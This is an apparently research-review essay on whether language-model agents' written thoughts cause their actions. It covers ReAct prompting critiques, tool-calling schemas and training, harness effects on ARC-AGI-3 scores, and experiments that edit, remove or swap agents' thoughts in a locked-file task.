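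The other explanation is that the agent didn't know the commands, which only the examples supply. Bhambri and colleagues arbitrarily paired each type of task with examples from another. For example, heating tasks got placing examples, placing tasks got examining examples, and cooling tasks got examples of placing two objects. In five of the six pairings, the examples leave out a command that the new task requires. An agent told to heat an egg, but shown only placing examples, would have to guess that the game accepts "heat egg 1 with microwave 1". The exception is placing two objects, which was paired with heating examples that contain every command the agent needs.

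The pencil task again suggests what went wrong. With two examining examples in the prompt, the model correctly planned to find a pencil and put it on a shelf. The agent found one on the desk but got stuck at the shelves. Examining tasks don't involve putting anything down, so the examples had never shown the agent the command for it. Eventually the model wrote that there were "no household members available to assist me". The missing command is only a likely cause, because the paper leaves out the agent's actions and the standard ReAct agent, which had matching examples, also got stuck at the shelves. Still, the thoughts in the run with examining examples don't suggest that the agent had mistaken its goal.

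Two smaller experiments with GPT-3.5-Instruct avoid the problem. In one, the examples showed how to place one object and the new task was to place two. The agent's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the examples were heating tasks, which include placing, and the new task was simply to place something. The rate fell from 18% to 0. The paper doesn't report how many games these runs included. The 134 games cover six task types, or about 22 games per type on average, so the second drop might be a difference of only four games. The first drop is probably too large to be chance. It is the paper's best evidence for template-following, because the new goal changed the plan but only required the agent to repeat commands it already had.

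Bhambri and colleagues did not test the foreign examples with the prompt that had no thoughts. The actions-only agent might have collapsed in the same way, in which case the result would apply to agents that learn a game from worked examples, whether or not they write thoughts. The researchers did test foreign examples with the thoughts moved to the start, and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with two foreign examples and to 28.3% with one. Even without the missing control, the two-object result counts against the stronger claims for ReAct, because a model that worked out the task in its thoughts should be able to go from one object to two.

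A single matching example was enough for most of the models. With one matching example and one from another task type, only GPT-3.5-Instruct did clearly worse than with two matching ones. Six examples, one of each type, also worked about as well as two matching ones, at least when the matching example came last, the position that had worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These results don't help decide between the two explanations, because a single matching example supplies both a template to copy and the missing command.

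The synonym test replaced words in the prompt with near-synonyms, such as "aerosol bottle" for "spray bottle", and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. This drop is hard to interpret because the printed prompt contains a mistake. The software replaced strings of letters wherever they occurred, so changing "pen" to "ballpointpen" also changed "open" to "oballpointpen". In the example, the agent enters "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" and the refrigerator opens. An agent that copied this command would fail at every closed container. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been sensitive to unfamiliar words, or it may have learned the invalid command from the example.

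With the same prompt, GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only 3 points and Claude 3 Opus about 7, and both drops could be due to chance. If the prompt also included the garbled command for these models, they presumably still opened things in the normal way, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

Giving the examples a different goal location and some pointless repetition had no clear effect on any model, although Bhambri and colleagues describe Claude 3 Opus as severely affected. When the examples showed the shortest solutions, both versions of GPT-4 unexpectedly roughly doubled their scores, to 50% and 53.3%, while the other three models' scores fell by amounts that could be due to chance. The task type was the same in both conditions, so something else about the examples, perhaps their length or their lack of a search, must have strongly affected GPT-4's scores.

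### Scores that partly measure formatting

Several results suggest that the household scores depend on whether the model writes in the form the simulator accepts. With the original prompt, every Claude 3 model scored 0%. After Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time with no extra words, Claude 3 Opus reached 56.6%. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%, averaged over six runs of 134 games. The instruction contains nothing about household tasks, so a score can fall to near zero even if the agent understands its goal as well as before. This is a reason for caution about the other near-zero scores.

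GPT-4o scored zero in every condition because it kept adding justifications before its actions. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a parser to remove them because they wanted to apply the same rules to every model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, also scored zero and used up its turns repeating incorrect actions.

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) reports very different scores for the same two models. It tested agents with and without thoughts on 134 household games, using a worked example in the prompt and explicit instructions about the output.

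| Model | No thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) | ReflAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

Thoughts raised the success rate of all four models. Only the 28-point gain for Llama-3.1-70B is clearly beyond chance, but the average over this and two other text environments also rose for every model. These gains are hard to reconcile with GPT-4-0613's drop from 70.0% without thoughts to 26.7% with them. That drop is far too large to be chance, and Bhambri and colleagues don't explain it beyond saying that it shows the futility of the method. The thoughts in the examples may have prompted GPT-4 to write in ways the simulator rejected, as GPT-4o did. Counting the rejected actions in each condition would help to settle this.

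In ReflAct, shown in the last column of the table, the model describes the agent's current state in relation to the goal instead of planning the next action. One ReAct example contains the thought "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it". The thought in the ReflAct example is that the agent is at cabinet 2 and has found the spray bottle, so it is closer to placing it on the toilet. The instruction in the prompt also changes to match, and together the two changes doubled the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new instruction from that of the new example, but the result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the content of thoughts has little influence.

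Bhambri and colleagues also measured how often the action right after a thought was invalid, meaning that the game didn't accept it. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, which never completed a game. The researchers conclude that the models can't put their thoughts into practice. They may be right, but the paper gives no rate for actions that didn't follow a thought, and those may have been invalid just as often.

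Many newer prompts for the game list the permitted actions at each turn. With such a list, agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) gave a badly formatted reply in 0.5% of turns and named an action that wasn't allowed in another 11.8%. These agents had also been trained on solved games, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the list alone.

The WebShop scores are too low to be much evidence about whether thoughts help. With ReAct, the models succeeded on 1% to 7% of the customers' instructions, compared with 40% for PaLM-540B in the original experiments. GPT-4-0613 and Claude 3 Opus were tested on only 50 instructions each, so a score of 4% is two correct purchases. When nearly every purchase fails, removing the thoughts or replacing them with a placebo can't lower the score by much, so similar scores are no evidence that the thoughts were useless. For GPT-4o, the main results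 give 4.64% without thoughts and 2.24% with them, but an appendix gives 8% and 4%, also for 500 instructions.

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because they sampled the instructions at random, which may have removed a resemblance between the example and the test instructions. But the original agent also had a single example for 500 different instructions, so its example can't have resembled them very closely either. Formatting trouble like that seen in the household game seems at least as likely a cause.

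### What newer models take from worked examples

The idea that examples teach form more than substance predates this dispute. According to *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), Min and colleagues found in 2022 that the format of worked examples mattered more than whether their answers were correct. Their experiments covered only classification, in which the model picks a label for a text. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024), by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, examined chain-of-thought prompts for planning problems. Bhambri and colleagues cite it as one of several papers that raise similar doubts about whether language models reason.

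Experiments on mathematics suggest that stronger models need the examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples on school and competition problems. The models did as well or better without examples once the researchers corrected an error in the scoring. The standard scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples had put their answers in a box, as instructed. The examples had raised the original scores mainly by teaching the models to write answers in a form the software could read.

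Cheng and colleagues also altered the examples far more than a placebo thought does, by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing all of them. In most settings, this hardly changed the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, but older models such as LLaMA2-7B solved more problems with intact examples, even under the corrected scoring. So dependence on examples varies with the model, and a result from GPT-3.5 may not hold for its successors. Mathematics is also easier than the household game in one respect, because the model doesn't have to learn the game's own commands from the prompt.

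Reasoning models, which are trained to write out thoughts before answering, can do worse with examples in the prompt than without. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, giving them the solved problems most similar to each question from a collection of 114,000. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on a set of hard science questions were smaller.

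The reason seems to be that the model copies steps from the solved example. In one case, the solved problem was to find two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, with the smallest possible difference. The new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, which was useful for the first problem but wrong for the second. This is template-following, but similarity has the opposite effect to the one Bhambri and colleagues found. Copying works in the household game because two cleaning tasks have the same solution, whereas two competition problems can share most of their words and still need different methods.

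Wang and colleagues then had the models compare the example with the new problem, write down what carried over, and solve the new problem with the example removed. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on AIME this way than with no example. The examples contained something useful, and the model could extract it when it could no longer copy.

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), a single worked example gave the best results on AIME 2024 for most sizes of a similar family of models, and further examples rarely helped. The paper reports a relative improvement of 467% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which must therefore have scored below 18% without the example. The example may have supplied something basic, such as the form of the answer. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on puzzles that change everyday rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528,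 a reasoning model, solved all of them without examples and between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Some models not trained to reason lost far more accuracy when given examples.

Examples can still be essential when an agent has to work in an unusual way. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt includes worked examples of how to break questions into parts. On Qwen3-32B, removing the examples caused large drops in performance on four sets of questions. The agent's F1 score, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one, was lower with written principles alone than with neither principles nor examples. The paper suggests that models apply this kind of structure by analogy with concrete cases rather than by following stated rules. This is close to the view of Bhambri and colleagues, though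 the model is newer and the setting is different.

Prompts no longer need examples to teach the household game. The prompts in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) contain the current observation, a list of permitted actions, and an instruction to reason before choosing, but no solved games. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the available actions and includes one worked example. With this kind of prompt, experimenters could repeat the foreign-example test while keeping every command visible, and run the agent with and without thoughts.

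## How tool-calling agents changed after few-shot prompting

Agents in 2022 learned how to act from worked examples in their prompts. Developers now train models to call tools, and the prompt describes the available tools, so a current agent often has no worked example to copy. It could still be following patterns from training, and researchers have begun to look for these by changing the tools.

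### A tool call, step by step

Each tool comes with a description in a fixed format, called a schema. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, print the schema for a thermostat control. It gives the tool's name, set_thermostat, a one-line description and three required arguments. The zone has to be one of four listed values, the mode one of five, and the temperature a whole number. If a user asks the agent to heat the downstairs to 20 degrees, the run goes roughly like this:

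1. The scaffold puts the schema and the request in the prompt.
2. The model writes a thought block, a passage of reasoning that the scaffold keeps separate from the reply.
3. The model names the tool and gives its arguments in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data: {"zone": "downstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 20}.
4. The scaffold checks the call against the schema. If the model has written "ground floor", which isn't a listed zone, the scaffold returns an error and the model can try again.
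5. If the call is valid, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

In the household game of 2022, the worked examples showed the model how to format commands, as a schema does now, and prompted it to write thoughts. Today models learn to write thoughts in training. OpenAI's models, for example, learn to write private reasoning before a reply or a tool call, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The household script passed each command to the game unchecked, and the game returned "Nothing happens" whether the command was badly worded or impossible. A schema check can show the model that the form of its call was wrong.

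The name ReAct is still used, but often only for the loop. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use databases and documents, runs every model as a ReAct agent with full tool schemas and describes the method as "a bare reason-act-observe loop". A recent score labelled "ReAct" may therefore come from an agent that was given no worked examples.

Some agents now write a short program that makes several tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares this with JSON calls. Two consecutive calls can take two model turns in JSON, whereas one script can contain both. With a script, the model writes its thoughts before seeing either result and can't write another between the calls.

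### What training supplies

One of the two main ways developers train tool-using agents is fine-tuning on trajectories. They collect traces of solved tasks and adjust the model to make the recorded actions more probable. Training lowers the average of −log π(a | h), where π(a | h) is the probability the model gives to the recorded action a after the history h. The model learns to imitate the traces, much as it continues from a worked example in a prompt, but fine-tuning also changes the model's weights. Yao and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2022, with 3,000 traces.

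In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, used this score:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

Nothing in the formula rewards a thought for being true or for matching the action that follows it.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 6,050 questions about places, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. The agent had twelve tools. In one run shown in the paper, a user gives a phone number and asks for the location. No tool finds a location directly from a phone number, so the model writes that it will look up the name first, and the agent then uses the name to get the coordinates. On 880 test questions about different places, accuracy was 29% before this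 training, 82% after fine-tuning and 91% after reinforcement learning.

Bhambri and colleagues suspected earlier agents of copying from the prompt, but copying can't explain these gains because the prompt showed the format of a single call and no solved question. However, the training and test questions used the same tools in the same kinds of sequence, so the agents may have memorised which tool name goes with which request.

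### Changing the tools after training

Lv and colleagues altered three of the tools, one at a time. The table shows the range of accuracy, in percent, across the three alterations.

| Change to one tool | No further training | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 82 | 91 |
| New name with the same meaning | 24–30 | 75–82 | 88–92 |
| Random name, such as "Tool_a2fb" | 22–23 | 60–68 | 79–91 |
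| New name, and the old name kept for a forbidden tool | 19–23 | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| Error message naming a replacement | 23–24 | 49–65 | 89–90 |

Not every question needs the altered tool, so the losses on the questions that do must be larger than these totals suggest.

The test replaced the names with random ones but kept the descriptions, so an agent that read them could still find the right tool. The fine-tuned agent lost 14 to 22 points, and the one trained by reinforcement learning lost at most 12. Lv and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties an agent to familiar names, while reinforcement learning makes it attend to what the tools do. This test alone doesn't establish that fine-tuning has that effect, because the model without further training lost 21% to 26% of its accuracy, about the same proportion as the fine-tuned one.

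The forbidden-tool test provides better evidence. The familiar name stayed on the list, but its description ruled out the old use, and a tool with a new name did the job instead. The fine-tuned agent scored 18 to 38 points lower than it did with the new name alone. It called the forbidden tool at a rate of 8% to 23%, against 2% to 8% for the model without further training, so fine-tuning had strengthened the tendency to use the old name. The other trained agent mostly avoided the forbidden tool but still lost 18 to 23 points. When the coordinates tool was forbidden, this agent almost never called it (0.14%), yet its accuracy still fell. It also made fewer calls per question, so it may sometimes have answered without looking up the coordinates.

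Fine-tuning also made the agent worse at responding to an error. When a tool's error message recommended a replacement, the untrained model usually switched to it. Lv and colleagues score the switch as e^−(n − 1), where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool, so an agent that switches after one failure scores 1. The untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, and the fine-tuned one between 0.12 and 0.32. In the runs the researchers examined, the fine-tuned model tended to treat the error as a success and continue with its plan. Its training traces contained only successful calls. The model trained by reinforcement learning had encountered errors in training and scored at least 0.98.

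Both trained agents failed a harder test, in which the descriptions reversed the order of the tools. The agent had previously used tool A to get the input for tool B, but now it had to use B first. Because the plan itself has to change, this test helps distinguish interpreting the task from following a template. Accuracy fell steeply, and both models often wrote as if the old order still held. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the agent not to rely on a tool's name, but not how to work out a new sequence.

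Accuracy fell less after more varied training. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the fine-tuning traces by renaming tools and adding unexpected errors and unsolvable tasks. The drop on the hardest forbidden-tool test shrank from 50% of the original accuracy to 4%, and the drop on reversed order shrank from 28% to 10%. Renaming tools alone, with no reordered examples, cut the reversed-order drop to 11%. The model must have learned something more general than the new names, perhaps to read the tool descriptions.

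### The right action in the wrong form

All of these results come from one small model, and Liu and colleagues found evidence that they may not extend to larger ones. They gave nine open models the same 2,748 requests with up to 32 versions of the tools, which differed only in how the model called the same underlying actions. Giving the tools random names cut the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, the model Lv and colleagues had used, from 54% to 27%, but changed no other model's rate by more than 3 points. Removing the descriptions while keeping the names also made little difference, presumably because either a name or a description is enough to identify a tool.

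Changes to the structure of a call lowered scores far more. In one version, the researchers merged all the tools for a given setting, such as home heating, into a single tool called "execute". To set the thermostat, the agent had to call "execute" with "set_thermostat" as an argument. The median loss was 19 points, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger Alibaba model, fell from 77% to 7%.

The model's failures were almost entirely a matter of form rather than understanding. It kept calling actions such as "set_thermostat" directly, as if they were still tools. When Liu and colleagues ran these calls instead of rejecting them, its success rate rose by 69 points. The model had chosen the right actions and values but written them in the wrong place. In a separate test, they forced only its first call into a valid form, and its success rate rose from 7% to 74%. After that first call, the model had a correct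 example in its own history to copy.

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 36% to 64% on the merged tools after the researchers added an instruction explaining how to call them. So it could follow the new form but didn't reliably infer it from the schema.

Newer models are less prone to this mistake but still make it. Two models from the Qwen3.5 series lost at most 4 points on the merged tool described above, but more than 60 when its arguments were grouped in one nested object. Liu and colleagues also tested two closed models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each model's success rate varied by 32 points across thirteen versions of the same tools.

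Training on the original tools didn't remove the problem. Reinforcement learning with only those tools raised Qwen3-4B's score on the merged version by 11 points, compared with 43 points when training rotated through seven versions, including the merged one. In a fine-tuning experiment, the benefit carried over to new combinations of the changes in the training data, but not to new kinds of change. The model appears to have learned a set of calling conventions that it could recombine, rather than how to work from any schema it was given.

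Tests with unseen tools look more encouraging. The agent in *ToolOmni* (2026) scored 52% with new tools from familiar categories and 56% with tools from new categories, which the paper attributes to general skills such as working out arguments and recovering from errors. But a new tool can be easier than an altered one because the agent hasn't already learned a different way to use it, and its schema may have the same form as those in the training data. The variety of the training data seems to matter too. *GenTool* (2025) reports that performance fell by 67% when the training included only cases similar to the test set.

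### Taking away the native format

Another way to measure the effect of training is to give a model the same tools without its native call format. In *MCPVerse* (2025), the researchers wrote the tool schemas into the prompt as ordinary text and explained how to call them. The score of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 62.3 to 35.6 with only a few tools available, and from 62.4 to 15.1 in a harder setting. The model often made up the tools' responses, although the prompt told it not to. The 2022 script had prevented this by stopping the model at "Observation 1:". *MCPVerse*'s explanation is a mismatch between the new format and the one in Claude's training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which started with much lower scores, did slightly better with the prompt.

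In *Live API-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o was much better at choosing tools with native calls than without them (an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.20) but worse at filling in their arguments (0.42 against 0.71). It completed 3% of the tasks either way.

These experiments change how the model writes an action, so they can't show whether a ReAct-style prompt still helps it reason. Testing that would require running the same model with the same native tools, with and without example thoughts in the prompt. Reasoning models complicate this comparison because they may write their own thoughts in both conditions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tried to measure the effect of removing thoughts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has no setting that turns them off and still wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning per step at its low setting.

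### What the scaffold keeps

In the 2022 loop, every thought stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, and anyone with the trace could read it. With a reasoning model, the provider may show outsiders the whole thought block, a summary of it or nothing. The scaffold may delete the block once the agent has acted. When the history grows too long, the scaffold also has to shorten it, either by cutting the oldest part or by compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. The trace a person reads can therefore differ from the text the model had when it chose an action.

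These choices can greatly affect scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the agent receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs models in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

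Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At equal reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. It is about 61 points even at "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain may therefore come from how the Provider Adapter handles the rest of the history. This is a guess, because ARC Prize reports no run with only one of the two features. It is unclear why the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

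The model and the games were the same for both scores, so the lower one can't be the limit of what Astra can work out. An agent can fail a game because the scaffold has discarded what it learned ten moves earlier. The higher score measures the model and the scaffold together. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed in the Standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

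The 99.9% score is still good evidence against the simplest form of template-following, because the prompt contained neither the rules nor a solved game. The agent also doesn't seem to have won by trying everything, since at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the scores don't measure how much practice on similar games during training prepared it for these.

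OpenAI had already found, with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, that a scaffold can make an agent look as if it doesn't understand a game. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The scaffold was deleting its private reasoning after every action, so it had to interpret the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI introduced the two settings one after the other but published a score only for both together, so we don't know how much each contributed. OpenAI was also testing its own model, though its explanation is consistent with the slow play.

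Comparisons between models can also go wrong when the scores come from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%.

The Provider Adapter scores better than the Standard harness but gives outsiders less to read, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves. In the Standard harness, a person can see the notes that Astra carried forward, though many are in Astra's own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

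## Whether the action follows the thought written before it

Bhambri and colleagues altered the thoughts in the worked examples, not the ones the agent wrote during the game. Other researchers have since tested directly whether a thought causes the action that follows it, by changing only that thought in the prompt. The test is easiest with open models, because anyone who runs one can fill in the thought block.

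### Four ways to change a thought

An agent that writes thoughts and one that doesn't soon end up in different situations, so comparing whole runs mixes the effect of one thought with the effects of everything before it. To avoid this, researchers save a prompt from the middle of a run and have the model complete it several times, each time with a different thought block.

| Change to the thought | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
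|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The agent needed either what the thought contained or the extra computation of writing it | The agent could choose this action without the thought |
| Replace it with filler of the same length | The content mattered, not just the extra text | The content wasn't needed |
| Edit one statement in it | The action depended on that statement | The statement was idle, or the rest of the thought made up for it |
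| Swap in a thought written for another situation | The thought can override the history | The history outweighed the thought, or both thoughts led to the same action |

When a thought is edited, an unchanged action is usually harder to interpret than a changed one. The action may have been determined before the thought began, or the model may have detected the edit and corrected it.

### A file system with changing locks

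Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi of the University of Toronto ran all four tests in *Computation, Not Memory* on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both models can write a thought block or answer directly.

The agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in the folder /logs or /archive and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and the report must be locked at the end. The first observation shows which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on one file. The agent learns which file, but not whether it is now locked. It can work this out from the file's last known state and the number of switches since then, or it can use a turn to run "stat", which reports whether one file is locked.

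The paper prints the history of one run in which Qwen3-8B wrote no thoughts. Only beta.log and gamma.log were in /logs, and the report was already locked.

| Command | Result | beta.log is now | gamma.log is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | List of locks | locked | locked |
| cd /logs | The agent enters the folder | locked | locked |
| ls | The agent sees both files; a job switches gamma.log | locked | unlocked |
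| stat gamma.log | "unlocked" | locked | unlocked |
| mv gamma.log | File archived; a job switches beta.log | unlocked | unlocked |
| stat beta.log | "unlocked" | unlocked | unlocked |
| mv beta.log | File archived; a job switches beta.log | locked | unlocked |
| stat beta.log | "locked" | locked | unlocked |
| done | The run ends | locked | unlocked |

The agent succeeded without writing a thought because it checked each file after each switch. An agent that reasoned from the history could have skipped these checks by inferring that gamma.log was unlocked, since it started locked and switched once. Moving beta.log on the third turn instead would have broken the rule, because that file was still locked.

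Mouseli and Moayedi count every command to move or delete a file in /logs as an attempt, and every attempt on a locked file as a violation. The violation rate is

V = violations / attempts

In the run above, V is 0 out of 2.

### Writing new thoughts and keeping old ones

A thought could help the agent in two ways. Writing it lets the model work out the locks before acting, and keeping it in the prompt gives the model a note to consult later. The researchers measured the two effects separately:

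Δ_gen = V(no thoughts) − V(thoughts written, then deleted)

Δ_ret = V(thoughts written, then deleted) − V(thoughts written and kept)

In every condition, the prompt kept all the observations and commands, so the agent had the information it needed to work out the locks. The researchers ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B. "Replies" in the table are the short texts, each ending in the command, that the model writes after the thought block.

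| Condition | Qwen3-8B, V (%) | Qwen3-8B, tasks completed (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, V (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 22.8 | 44 | 15.2 | 35 |
| Thoughts written, only commands kept | 1.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 53 |
| Thoughts written, replies kept | 2.3 | 74 | 3.7 | 53 |
| Thoughts written, everything kept | 1.4 | 76 | 3.4 | 65 |

For Qwen3-8B, Δ_gen is 20.9 points and Δ_ret is 0.5, which could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, Δ_gen is 10.4 points and Δ_ret is 1.4. So most of the benefit came from writing a thought at the moment of action, even if the scaffold deleted it immediately afterwards. The agents with thoughts also completed more tasks, so they didn't avoid violations just by doing less.

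The condition without thoughts is unusually strict because the scaffold ends the prompt with "CMD:" and allows only twelve tokens. The system prompt, which is the same in every condition, still tells the model to write its reasoning before the command. This conflict may have caused some of the errors.

In most of its violations, the agent without thoughts moved a file that its prompt showed was locked, so losing count of the switches was rarely the problem. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file that the history had last shown as locked and that no job had switched since. Thoughts almost eliminated errors on files whose locks had never changed, so they seem to have helped the model apply the rule as well as keep track of the locks.

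Old thoughts were more useful when the model couldn't write a new one. The researchers took 400 saved decisions for each model and had the model choose the command without writing a new thought. Keeping the old thoughts and replies cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per hundred decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Keeping only the replies worked about as well. Part of the gain came from moving fewer files. With its old thoughts but no new one, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files, compared with 67 when it wrote a new thought and had no old ones. Old thoughts also helped in sixteen-turn episodes even when Qwen3-8B wrote new ones, and keeping everything cut its violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

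One version of the experiment resembled the original ReAct prompts, with a plain-text history and a short worked example that had a sentence of reasoning before each command. When the scaffold deleted earlier thoughts from the history, Qwen3-8B mostly stopped writing new ones, and 87% of its turns contained fewer than 20 characters of reasoning, compared with 13% when the scaffold kept the thoughts. The base version of the model, which has no chat training, behaved similarly. Whether the model wrote a thought seems to have depended on whether the turns just above contained one, a clear case of template-following. In the normal chat format, however, the model wrote a thought at every turn, whatever the scaffold had deleted.

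### Notes that go out of date

An old thought can also mislead the agent. Suppose the model correctly writes that beta.log is unlocked, and a background job then locks the file. The thought is now wrong but remains in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 such moments for each model and compared what the agent did with and without the announcement of the switch. The table shows how often the agent moved the file named in the old thought, with the old replies kept in the prompt.

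| Model | New thought? | Moves without the switch | Moves after the switch locks the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 of 75 | 17 of 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 of 75 | 1 of 75 |

Without a new thought, Qwen3-8B acted almost as if the switch hadn't happened. It did better when the scaffold had deleted its notes, moving the locked file only 10 times. With a new thought, both models responded much more strongly to the switch, and Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file first.

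Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file 21 times after writing a new thought. In all 21 cases, a job had switched the same file earlier in the history. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had switched "again" but still wrote that it was unlocked. The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence explaining that each line was a separate event. In a rerun, this cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

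When the switch changed the right action, the agent's action often changed too, which is evidence that it interprets the task. The effect of the labels is evidence against this, because they contained almost nothing that the agent couldn't have worked out from the order of the history. An agent that fully understood the history shouldn't have needed them.

### Five thought blocks for the same history

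The ReAct experiments of 2022 had no filler control to separate the effect of a thought's content from the effect of the extra text. Mouseli and Moayedi included one when they completed 400 saved prompts per model with five different thought blocks. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file were violations.

| Thought block | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
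| Dots, as many as the tokens in the model's own thought | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| The model's thought about another history | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Empty, followed by a correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own thought about this history | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

(These rates are higher than in the full runs because the saved prompts come from the third turn or later, and the software always picked the most probable token.)

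The dots had no clear effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Thoughts about another history were fluent and on topic, but they didn't help Qwen3-8B either. With them, the model attempted fewer moves, and most of those were on locked files. The benefit therefore depended on what the thought contained about the current history.

More surprisingly, Qwen3-8B committed more violations with the correct table than with an empty block, even though the table supplied everything the agent needed to know about the locks. The model issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and only 18 checks instead of 155. It often moved files that the table listed as locked. The model's own thoughts must have contained something that the table lacked, most likely a conclusion about which commands the rule allowed.

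### Thoughts written for a different history

For the swap, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started locked or unlocked. Nothing later in the history mentioned the file's lock. The model wrote a thought for each prompt. The researchers then exchanged the thoughts and had the model produce only the next command. The table shows how many times the agent moved the file.

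| The file is | Thought block | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Empty | 4 | 9 |
| Unlocked | Empty | 18 | 31 |
| Locked | Written for this copy | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocked | Written for this copy | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked copy | 43 | 41 |

When the thoughts were swapped, the agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. Even when the file really was unlocked, the agent moved it in only 45 pairs, because it often had something else to do first. Swapping the thoughts therefore produced nearly the whole effect of unlocking the file. Changing the history while keeping the thought the same affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

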